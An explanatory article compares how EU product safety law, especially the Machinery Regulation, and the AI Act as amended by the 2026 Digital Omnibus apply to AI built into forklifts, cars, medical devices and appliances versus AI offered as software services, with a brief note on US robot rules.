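# Regulating AI embedded in physical products versus AI offered as software services

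## What product safety law and software rules each control

Some AI is built into physical products, such as a forklift that brakes for pedestrians, a car that keeps to its lane, or a scanner that marks suspected tumours. Other AI is offered as software alone, such as a chatbot on a website or a model on a remote server that other firms' programs call over the internet. Product safety law, the older body of rules, applies to products with a stated use and requires the maker to show that a product is safe for that use before selling it. Laws written specifically for AI date from the 2020s, and their duties fall mainly on the firms that develop AI software and the organisations that use it.

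The European Union has the most detailed law on both product safety and AI software. Its product laws cover machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices, vehicles and many other goods. Its AI Act of 2024 covers AI software, including some of the software inside those products, so the two overlap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed part of the boundary between them and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

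### The life of a regulated product

Suppose a firm builds a forklift truck with a camera and an AI system that detects people in the truck's path and applies the brakes. An AI system is a complete piece of AI software that turns inputs into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU law for such a truck is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive.

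The maker first defines the truck's intended purpose, which determines what it has to test and so affects most of the later steps. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine must be safe when its owner installs and maintains it properly and uses it as intended or in reasonably foreseeable conditions. A truck for moving pallets in a warehouse with marked walkways needs testing in that setting. The maker cannot simply narrow the purpose to limit what it must consider, because it also has to account for foreseeable misuse and, if consumers might use the machine, for their knowing less than professionals. The AI Act has a similar concept. Its amended text, set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bases the intended purpose on the instructions for use, technical documentation, sales material and statements, so a claim in a brochure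 can widen it.

Next the maker works out what could go wrong. Low sun might blind the camera. The software might miss a person crouching behind a pallet, or brake hard for a shadow with a heavy load raised on the forks. The EU leaves this risk assessment to the maker, reasoning that the maker knows the design best. The assessment must cover how components affect each other, software updates the maker already foresees, and any designed-in changes in the machine's behaviour as it becomes more autonomous.

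The essential requirements, which are mandatory health and safety provisions in an annex to the regulation, address those hazards. They set the result a product must achieve and leave most of the engineering to the maker. Makers usually follow harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A maker who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards are voluntary. The European Union's *Conformity assessment*, an official guide for businesses, states that a maker may instead rely on national standards or its own specifications, but must then explain in more detail why the product complies.

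The maker then has to demonstrate all this in a conformity assessment. According to the European Union's official guide *CE marking*, no central EU body grants permission to sell. The maker carries out the assessment or arranges for it, and remains responsible even after subcontracting the design or production.

How much of the assessment the maker may do alone depends on the product. For machinery there are three cases:

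- Most machines appear on no special list. The maker checks its own design and production, writes up the evidence and signs.
- For some riskier categories the maker may still check alone, but only if it has followed harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor.
- For a shorter list of categories, an outside assessor always takes part.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, may add a category to the strictest list if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition. These conditions include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods when applied to a new technology, which is arguably the case for software that learns.

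The European Commission tells manufacturers that they cannot check the safety of higher-risk products alone. The outside assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised for this work. It can examine a specimen of the design, and the manufacturer then keeps production consistent with that specimen. Alternatively, it can approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or verify units one by one.

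Makers choose their notified body from an official database and pay for the assessment, which creates a conflict of interest. The Machinery Regulation limits it in several ways. A notified body and its assessors may not design, make, supply or use the machines they assess (beyond what the body needs for its own work), and may not sell advice that would compromise their judgement. Managers' and assessors' pay may not depend on how many assessments they complete or on the results. These rules keep individual assessors from profiting by a pass, but the body still has an incentive to satisfy makers so that they return.

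Once the assessment succeeds, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the letters CE on the truck. If a notified body took part, its four-digit number goes beside them. By signing, the maker takes responsibility for the entire product, including components and systems from other suppliers, so a forklift maker that buys its detection software from another company is still responsible to the authorities for the truck. The maker must keep the technical file for at least ten years. National authorities may demand the source code or programming logic in that file if they cannot check compliance without it.

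The CE marking refers to the day the truck first reached the market. After that, the maker must test samples where the risk justifies it and, if necessary, keep a register of complaints. If it finds that the truck does not comply, it must repair the fault, withdraw the trucks still in the supply chain or recall those that customers already have. If the truck is dangerous, the maker must also inform the national market surveillance authorities at once. These authorities can also make their own checks. An owner or third party who alters the truck, physically or through its software, in a way the maker did not plan must carry out a new assessment if the change creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk and the truck then needs significant new protective measures.

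Cars fall outside the Machinery Regulation. The EU uses type approval, in which a public authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. The US uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicles comply and the regulator acts afterwards.

### A model on someone else's server

AI can also be supplied without a physical product such as a truck. A model developer trains a general-purpose AI model, one able to do many different tasks, and supplies it to others. It often does so through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software use a model running on the developer's servers. The customer's program sends a request, perhaps a photograph with a question about it, and receives the model's answer. The customer never holds a copy of the model.

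Few of the steps that product safety law applies to a forklift carry over easily to AI offered as a software service. A developer that offers one model for translation, programming, correspondence and image description has no single use to state, so it has no bounded list of hazards to assess. An assessor can inspect one forklift from the production line and expect the next to match it. A software service has no equivalent unit to inspect, because API customers get answers from whatever version is on the servers that day. Unless the contract fixes a version, the developer can change the model overnight for every customer, so evidence about its condition on the first day of sale soon loses value.

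Recall is the one step that is easier for software services. A forklift maker has to find each truck and send a technician, while the developer of an AI service can switch off a faulty version for everyone at once. The AI Act's definition of recall covers disabling an AI system as well as getting it back.

EU legislators dealt with the lack of a specific purpose by separating the model from the system in the AI Act. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can integrate into many systems or applications, however the developer supplies it. The model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface, task instructions, filters, or a connection to a vehicle's brakes. The Act applies the concepts borrowed from product law to the system. A system's intended purpose is the use its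 provider intends for it. The provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems, which must meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban.

The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Model developers have separate duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026.

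Some finished systems do not fit neatly into this split because they are nearly as open-ended as the models they are built on. The Act calls these general-purpose AI systems. One example is a chatbot that will draft a letter, explain a contract or discuss a rash. It has a provider and an interface, but its purpose is hard to define.

There are also far fewer standards for AI than for machines. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing, they had published one, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Makers of ordinary machinery can rely on the presumption of conformity for much of their work, but for now providers of high-risk AI mostly cannot.

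Whether EU product law covers software depends on whether and how the software serves a regulated product, rather than on how it is delivered. Under the Machinery Regulation, software that performs a safety function and that a firm sells separately is itself a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) takes the same approach to the AI Act. Under the guidelines, AI that a firm supplies as a software update, an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk through product law if it meets the same conditions as built-in AI. The guidelines are a draft and predate the July amendments, but the wording of the Act supports this reading, since it defines a safety component by what the component does and what happens if it fails.

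### One model, four firms

A hypothetical case helps compare the two bodies of law. A model developer sells API access to a single model that handles images and language, and four firms build on it.

| Firm | What it builds on the model | Stated purpose | EU product law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift maker | Camera system on a truck | Detect people and brake | Machinery Regulation |
| Carmaker | Voice assistant, later a driving function | Carry out spoken requests; later, help to drive the car | Vehicle type approval |
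| Device maker | Scan-reading software | Point out signs of disease to a doctor | Medical device law |
| Software firm | Web assistant | Answer visitors' questions | None of these |

The first three firms are downstream manufacturers because each builds another firm's model into a product that it sells under its own name. The software firm does much the same without a regulated product, and it may not put a CE mark on its assistant unless an EU rule provides for one. The AI Act uses the term "deployers" for organisations that use the finished systems, such as the warehouse with the forklifts or the hospital with the scan reader.

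The forklift maker has the most immediate engineering problem. If its truck needs a remote server to brake, the risk assessment has to cover lost connections and slow replies as well as a blinded camera. The carmaker's risk can change even if the developer doesn't alter the model. A voice assistant that mishears a request for a radio station is a nuisance, but a mistake by the same model could be dangerous if it is helping to steer. Conversely, if the developer updates the model to read handwriting better, the forklift, the car, the scan reader and the web assistant may all behave slightly differently, and the four firms may not know why.

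## How EU law decides when AI in a product is high-risk

Only high-risk AI systems have to meet the AI Act's full requirements, and a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, that can make a system high-risk whether or not it is part of a physical product. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, so the forklift maker, the carmaker and the device maker all have to start there.

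A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It is itself a product under one of the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, or it is a safety component of such a product.
2. That product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, meaning one that involves somebody other than the maker.

Annex I of the AI Act lists laws rather than products. These laws cover products including toys, lifts, gas appliances, pressure equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft, and consumer goods are not exempt. A new kind of product can be included only if legislators widen one of the listed laws or add another.

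The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, give the most detailed reading of both conditions. The Commission had missed its 2 February deadline for them, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026). It took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the general part of the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). The draft also quotes the definition of a safety component from before the July amendments.

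### Safety components

AI counts as a product in its own right when a firm sells it independently, with its own intended purpose, and a listed law regulates it directly, as with software that reads medical scans. Most AI inside machines, cars and appliances can fall under these rules only as a component, so its classification depends heavily on what makes a component a safety component.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the definition of "safety component" but kept its two alternative tests. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, which now expressly means that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. The Commission's draft treats this definition as self-contained, so a forklift maker cannot rely on the Machinery Regulation's definition of the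 same term.

The first limb depends on what the provider intends, as shown by its documents and advertising. The second depends on how the product behaves when the AI fails, so the evidence is the system's architecture and an analysis of its failure modes. The Commission counts wrong outputs, loss of service, late responses and gradual drift in performance as failures. The danger must be more than theoretical, and the failure must increase a hazard rather than only cause inconvenience or lost money.

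One of the draft's examples is a camera system that watches a robot cell, the area in which an industrial robot works, and stops or slows the robot if it detects a person inside. The system is a safety component under the first limb because its maker intends it to prevent injury, so nobody needs to work out how it might fail.

Household gas appliances illustrate the second limb. An AI system that optimises combustion is meant to save energy, which is not a safety function. But if the appliance's design means that a fault in the AI could lead to carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, the AI is a safety component. An AI system that only sets heating times from the household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is discomfort or a higher bill.

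The condition about the appliance's design matters because a maker could fit an independent cut-off that keeps combustion safe whatever the AI does, and then presumably argue that a fault in the AI endangers nobody. That would take the AI out of the high-risk class. This seems like a good incentive to fit a cut-off, though it relies heavily on the maker's own failure analysis.

Lane assistance in a car is classified the same way as combustion control. A carmaker may present it as improving the driving experience, but it can cause a collision if it steers unexpectedly. A maker therefore cannot keep a dangerous system out of the class by advertising only comfort, although advertising a safety benefit can bring a system in.

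A music recommender in a connected toy meets neither limb. A toy that holds conversations with a child would be much harder to classify, because the Commission counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health.

The July amendments also added limits to Article 6. Under the new paragraph 1a, AI that a firm uses solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. Paragraph 1b overrides this for any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, so combustion control and lane assistance still count as safety components.

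Formally, the two paragraphs change little. After the override, paragraph 1a removes only AI that has no safety function and whose failure would do no harm, which the definition already excluded. The legislators said they wanted clarity, because they thought the old definition left providers unsure and risked making the high-risk class too broad.

The definition of a safety component covers danger to property as well as to people, while paragraph 1b refers only to "health and safety". For example, an AI system might tune a pressure vessel on an unstaffed site purely for efficiency, where a fault could wreck the equipment but hurt nobody. That system looks like a safety component under the definition, but arguably isn't one under paragraph 1a. The draft guidelines can't resolve this because they predate both paragraphs.

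### The outside assessor

Many products never need an outside assessor, so the AI inside them is not high-risk under Article 6(1), however badly it could fail. This is because legislators chose to build on the risk ranking already in each product law.

Under the toy, machinery and radio equipment laws, makers of certain products may check the products themselves, a procedure called internal control, if they apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. It is harder to say whether these products are "required" to undergo third-party assessment, since their makers can lawfully avoid using a notified body.

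The Commission considers the condition met even when the maker can avoid an outside assessor by following standards. In its reading, the condition depends on whether the product law imposes extra scrutiny on that type of product, and internal control tied to mandatory standards counts as an equivalent form of extra scrutiny. The maker's choice of procedure therefore does not affect the class. Otherwise two identical toys could fall into different classes because one maker applied a standard and the other hired a notified body. Among the three groups of machinery, the categories that always need an outside assessor meet the condition, as do those that need one only when the maker has not followed the standards. Ordinary machines do not meet it.

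The draft's position that internal control does not take a product out of the high-risk class is better supported than most of the draft. The same position appears in the preamble to the EU's 2025 toy safety regulation. The amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act, which governs conformity assessment, also provides for high-risk AI in products whose makers use internal control, which would make no sense if internal control took a product out of the class.

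Under the new paragraph 1c, outside checks unrelated to health or safety no longer count toward making AI high-risk. For example, a device with a radio transmitter may need a notified body solely because of its use of the radio spectrum or its electromagnetic interference. The draft guidelines mention smart door locks as possible safety components in some designs. Without paragraph 1c, the AI in such a lock might have become high-risk because the lock's antenna required an outside check.

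### Remote services and later updates

The two tests in the definition concern a component's purpose and the consequences of its failure, so it does not matter where the code runs or when it is delivered. A forklift that fails to detect a pedestrian is just as dangerous whether its detection software runs on a distant server or on a computer in the truck.

The rule also covers software supplied separately from the product. Otherwise, a maker could avoid it by selling a truck without its detection software and sending the software as a download the next day. A heating controller that only sets schedules is outside the high-risk class, but an update that lets it control the burner could bring it in, even though the hardware is the same.

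The same applies when another firm sells the software separately. The Commission expects the whole product's safety assessment to cover that software. But the test applies to AI systems with a particular role in a product, so a general-purpose model does not become high-risk just because a forklift maker's system calls it.

### Section A and Section B

Annex I has two lists of product laws. A system that meets both conditions is high-risk under either list, but the consequences differ greatly between the lists.

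Section A now contains eleven laws, including those on toys, lifts, gas appliances, radio equipment and medical devices. They follow a common EU template with CE marking and a choice of assessment procedures. For these products, the AI Act's requirements apply directly. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their training and test data, write technical documentation, keep logs, inform users, allow for human oversight, and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also need a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for developing and checking their AI.

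All this happens within the assessment that the product law already requires. Notified bodies already working under a Section A law may assess the AI requirements too, if their existing authorisation covered certain tests of independence and competence. They have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, their interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about half a year before the product rules start to apply. The article itself sets only the deadline for seeking designation, so it is unclear whether there will be a gap.

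Under Article 43(3), makers need not hire a notified body merely because their product contains high-risk AI. But where the product law allows internal control only for makers that apply harmonised standards, those who choose it must also apply harmonised standards for AI, or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself), covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A full set of harmonised standards for AI does not exist yet.

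Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains, tractors and ships' equipment, among others. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery there too, and the Commission has proposed the same move for medical devices. For high-risk AI in these products, almost all of the Act falls away. What remains is Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112:

- Article 6(1) remains so that there is still a way to tell which systems are high-risk.
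- Article 60a is new. It lets each EU state allow makers to test such systems in real-world conditions before sale. A state that does so must adopt a framework, notify the Commission and require a test plan that the maker agrees with the authority.
- Articles 102 to 110 mostly amend the sector laws themselves. They direct the Commission to consider the AI Act's requirements when it writes detailed rules for each sector.
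- Articles 111 and 112 deal with systems already on the market and with reviews of the Act.

The provisions on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, apply only once the sector law has taken in the AI requirements.

When the Commission writes detailed rules on AI safety components in aircraft, it must take the AI Act's requirements "into account". This is weaker than a duty to copy them, and the regulation sets no deadline. The legislators were stricter about machinery, setting a deadline of 2 August 2028 for the equivalent rules.

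A system can therefore be classified as high-risk without having to meet any of the Act's technical requirements. This is true of lane assistance until the vehicle rules change, and of the robot-cell camera until the new machinery rules apply. Of the three safety components described above, only the combustion control will have to meet the Act's requirements directly.

### Removing duplicate duties

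Makers of Section A products can face two sets of duties on the same subject, because a product law may already require risk management, technical files or a quality system. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission remove the overlap by limiting specific duties in Articles 9 to 15, which contain most of the technical requirements, and in Articles 17 to 25, which contain most of the duties on providers, importers and distributors.

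The limitation is allowed only if the product law provides equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights on the point concerned, and the overall level of protection is not reduced. The Commission must specify the systems, duties and conditions by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers it to adopt. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block an act within three months of receiving it, and either can extend that period by another three months.

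It's hard to say how much Article 2(13) will remove. Documentation and quality management requirements look easiest to remove, since product laws already require similar work. Rules on biased training data look much harder, because product safety law mostly deals with physical harm. The regulation's preamble also states that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". That is in tension with Article 2(13), which would have almost no effect if the statement were entirely true.

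Other provisions reduce the overlap without removing any duty. Makers may already build their assessment of AI risks into existing risk and quality management systems, and the Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to do this. A high-risk system that satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

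### The new dates and the missing standards

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The Digital Omnibus delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, as the law firm William Fry notes in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

Published accounts differ on when the change became law. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026 as the date of adoption. The Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June, signature on 8 July, publication on 24 July and entry into force three days later.

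The delay also lets more products avoid the requirements permanently. If a maker lawfully puts one unit of a system on the EU market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Manufacturers with long, stable production runs benefit most. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

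The legislators said they postponed the dates mainly because standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act depends on. The legislators concluded that keeping the old dates would have raised compliance costs without good reason.

After missing both of their 2025 deadlines, CEN and CENELEC decided to publish a standard without the usual formal vote if the public enquiry on the draft was positive, and to deal with the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. Skipping the vote saves time, but makers may have to work with a first version whose known problems have not been fixed.

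The first result was EN 18286, a quality management standard that is not tied to any one sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard supporting the AI Act. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has listed it in the Official Journal, so publication by the standards bodies has no legal effect by itself. The Commission listed EN 18286 in October, and the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

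EN 18286 does little to help a maker use internal control. It covers quality management, which is one of the Act's obligations on providers (Article 17). Article 43(3) instead requires standards for the technical requirements, which are in the section before those obligations. A maker that fully follows EN 18286 still has no harmonised standard for risk management, data quality or human oversight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists standards on these three subjects among those still in development.

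The number of published standards can overstate how much help manufacturers have. A Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, gives 18 published standards and 35 in development for the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. The published standards it highlights include several technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which do not help a boiler maker show that its combustion control is safe.

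The people affected also know fairly little about how the standards are developed. In late November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The risk management standard probably matters most to product makers, because the rest of a safety case builds on the risk assessment. It was still a draft in autumn 2026. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), held its public enquiry on the text from 11 September to 11 November. The enquiry ended less than 21 months before the requirements start to apply to products.

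## Machinery and industrial robots

The EU's current machinery law, a 2006 directive, has no specific rules on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, adds such rules and replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Dealers may still sell machines that makers put on the market under the directive before that date. This exemption covers individual machines, whereas the AI Act's grace period covers a whole type and model. A forklift of an old design must therefore meet the new rules if the maker first sells that particular truck in February 2027.

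### Self-evolving behaviour

The maker of an ordinary machine such as a forklift may normally check it alone. Part A of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, which is separate from the AI Act's Annex I, lists the products that always need a notified body. Four of its six entries are mechanical, such as vehicle servicing lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The other two concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components that perform safety functions through machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with such systems built in, but "in respect only of those systems". A notified body would therefore examine the forklift's detection system, while the maker could still check the mast, forks and frame itself.

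The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025), a testing company, warns that the term covers more than many technologists might assume. The term is hardest to apply to a frozen model, which learned to recognise people during development and doesn't change after sale. Many safety systems probably use frozen models, because a maker can test them and rely on the results.

In ordinary usage, "self-evolving" suggests a system that changes by itself once it is in use. The rules on risk assessment support this reading, since they refer to hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life. The preamble to the European Union's regulation also describes machines that can "learn to perform new actions".

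On the other hand, the regulation bars a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could be dangerous. A safety system that retrained itself in a warehouse would have trouble meeting that requirement. If the two entries covered only such systems, they would cover almost nothing. That is a fairly strong reason to include frozen models, though a court could still rule either way.

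Machinery makers' associations have called the entries unclear, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, while ETUC, the European trade union confederation, considers them clear. The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide. By 11 November 2026 its expert group had approved four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and power lines, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The editors had not yet fully agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions.

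The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects whether AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which depends on whether the product needs outside assessment. Suppose a frozen model does not count as self-evolving. If a forklift maker builds the model into its own truck, the truck needs no outside assessor, so the AI is not high-risk. But if a supplier sells the same software separately as a device for detecting people, it falls under Part B of the machinery list, where a maker can avoid a notified body only by following standards. On the Commission's reading, that is enough to make the AI high-risk. The same code could therefore fall into different classes depending on how a firm sells it.

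### Control systems, tampering and records

The essential requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation apply to any machine that presents the relevant hazard, regardless of who checks it. Under section 1.2.1, neither "a fault in the hardware or the logic of the control system" nor "errors in the control system logic" may lead to a hazardous situation.

This is hard to apply to a neural network. If the forklift's camera system misses a person crouching behind a pallet, every part may have worked as its engineers designed it. Calling the miss an error in the logic would mean that no camera system fully complies, because all of them sometimes miss people. The annex allows for such limits. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the maker must come as close to it as possible. The regulation gives no figure for acceptable misses, so the maker and any notified body have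 to decide how many to accept.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy must meet further requirements. Such a machine may not perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". It must be correctable at all times to keep it safe. Its software-based safety systems must record data on safety decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.

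To prevent tampering, Section 1.1.9 requires that connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, not create a hazardous situation. The maker must identify and protect the software and data on which the machine's compliance depends. The machine must show which safety software is installed and collect "evidence of a legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in that software. Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of safety software versions covering five years after each upload, and control systems that can withstand foreseeable malicious attacks.

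Manufacturers asked for the cybersecurity rules to be delayed until 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start. The Commission foresaw no delay when its machinery experts met in April, according to the draft minutes (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). The standards bodies were aiming to publish EN 50742, a standard on tampering, in October 2026.

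Both kinds of record exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a scenario in which a forklift's AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, and the driver has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. From January 2027 a self-evolving braking system must record data on its decisions, so some record should exist. But these provisions give the driver no right to see it, and a log of decisions may not reveal a problem in the training data.

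Section 1.3.7 requires protection for people that suits both "human-machine coexistence in a shared space without direct collaboration" and direct interaction, and it covers the psychological stress of working with the machine. Under section 1.1.6, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must, where relevant, tell its operators "what it is going to do and why". A screen message such as "stopping, person ahead" might be enough, although it would not explain how the model reached that conclusion.

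The rules on physical barriers may cause problems for robots that work without fences. At the April meeting, France argued that a planned revision of ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, conflicts with the regulation. The draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, but France reads the regulation as requiring physical barriers. The experts broadly agreed that the draft needs improvement.

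A driverless forklift must meet extra rules. It must work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people and obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment requires it. Where the rules require a remote supervisor, the supervisor may only stop the truck, start it or move it to a safe position, and the truck must not run while the supervisory function is off. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives the commands.

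### What the AI Act adds

The table sets the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems beside the closest rules in the Machinery Regulation.

| AI Act | Closest machinery rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, with regular updates | Risk assessment, including foreseeable later changes | No duty of regular review after sale |
| Data quality | Technical file describes the data and testing, "where appropriate" | No standard for the data themselves |
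| Technical documentation | Technical file, with source code if authorities need it | Small |
| Logs, which providers keep for at least six months | One year for safety decisions, five for software versions | Authorities alone may request them |
| Human oversight | Stop controls, correction, remote supervision | No help for people in interpreting outputs or avoiding over-reliance |
| Accuracy | None | No duty to declare accuracy |
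| Robustness and cybersecurity | Rules on control systems and tampering | No specific mention of attacks such as poisoned training data |
| Quality management | Full system only if the maker chooses that form of assessment | Only production controls for other makers |
| Monitoring after sale | Sample tests and a complaints register where appropriate | No plan for collecting performance data |

Data quality is the most important gap. The AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and requires the provider to look for biases. If the forklift maker's detector learned from images that include few people in wheelchairs, the Machinery Regulation would require the maker to deal with the danger if its risk assessment identified it, but not to check the data for such omissions. The Machinery Regulation also has no direct counterpart to the AI Act's accuracy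 requirement, so the maker and its assessor largely decide how many missed detections are acceptable.

The Machinery Regulation is stricter than the AI Act in some respects. It sets longer minimum periods for keeping records and limits the machine's physical movements. It also requires a notified body to assess self-evolving safety systems, while the AI Act generally leaves the choice of assessor to the product law.

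### The transfer of July 2026

The AI Act would have filled these gaps directly if machinery had stayed in Section A of its Annex I, but the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved it to Section B in July. The legislators wanted to avoid overlapping rules and thought the sector's specific nature justified separate treatment.

EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, expects machinery makers to avoid a separate AI Act assessment (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). This would probably save them little, because under Section A the AI Act's checks would have formed part of the machinery assessment anyway.

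The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission a much firmer instruction for machinery than for aircraft. It requires the Commission to add new AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring and serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act's.

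Protection could still be weaker than under Section A. The AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically from 2 August 2028, but the rules for machinery now depend on the Commission finishing its work. The European Parliament or the Council can also block a delegated act within two months, or four if either extends the period. The Digital Omnibus has no fallback if the new rules are late.

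The Commission's power covers "health and safety requirements", which fits a detector that misses wheelchair users but fits the AI Act's wider protection of fundamental rights less well.

Under the AI Act, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. This duty also no longer applies to AI that is high-risk only because of its role in machinery, and the Commission is not required to carry it over. General EU workplace safety law still requires employers to inform and train workers about their equipment.

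### From January 2027 to August 2028

Between the two dates, a manufacturer has to meet the Machinery Regulation as it stands, including notified-body assessment of self-evolving safety systems and the rules on control, tampering and records. None of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems apply to the manufacturer during this period. In Northern Ireland, where EU product rules still apply, the Department for the Economy (2026) similarly sees no immediate new obligations for machinery in general from the transfer.

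Ståhl and Romani call this period a "two-year limbo", which is fair for data quality and accuracy. Machinery would have had the same wait if it had stayed in Section A, though, because the Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for products to 2 August 2028. The transfer mainly adds uncertainty about what the requirements will be.

Certificates issued under the 2006 directive remain valid until they expire. According to the Commission's April minutes, however, a machine with such a certificate still has to meet any new AI or cybersecurity requirements that apply to it. Its maker can get a supplementary certificate from a notified body for those requirements alone.

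The standards bodies and their consultants were reviewing about 670 existing standards for use under the new regulation, and the Commission planned to add restrictions where they don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. A maker could therefore follow an old standard in full and still have no presumption of conformity for its AI.

Under the Digital Omnibus, until machinery standards for AI exist, a high-risk system that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards or common specifications is presumed to conform with the machinery requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems". This presumption is of little use at present because the AI standard that the Commission listed in October, EN 18286, covers quality management, on which Annex III has no requirement yet.

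Later AI standards may help more, but on their own they probably won't let makers of Part B products avoid a notified body, because that option requires standards specific to the category of machinery.

### Robots in the United States

No US agency approves industrial robots before sale. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates the employers that use them. A 1970 law requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules on guarding machines and cutting off power during maintenance apply to them.

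Voluntary standards fill in much of the detail. They can also have some legal weight, because OSHA can cite them as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard. The main robot standard is R15.06, the American version of the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 10218. ISO published a new edition in 2025, the first since 2011, and the American version followed later that year. The standard has separate parts for the robot and its installation in a workplace.

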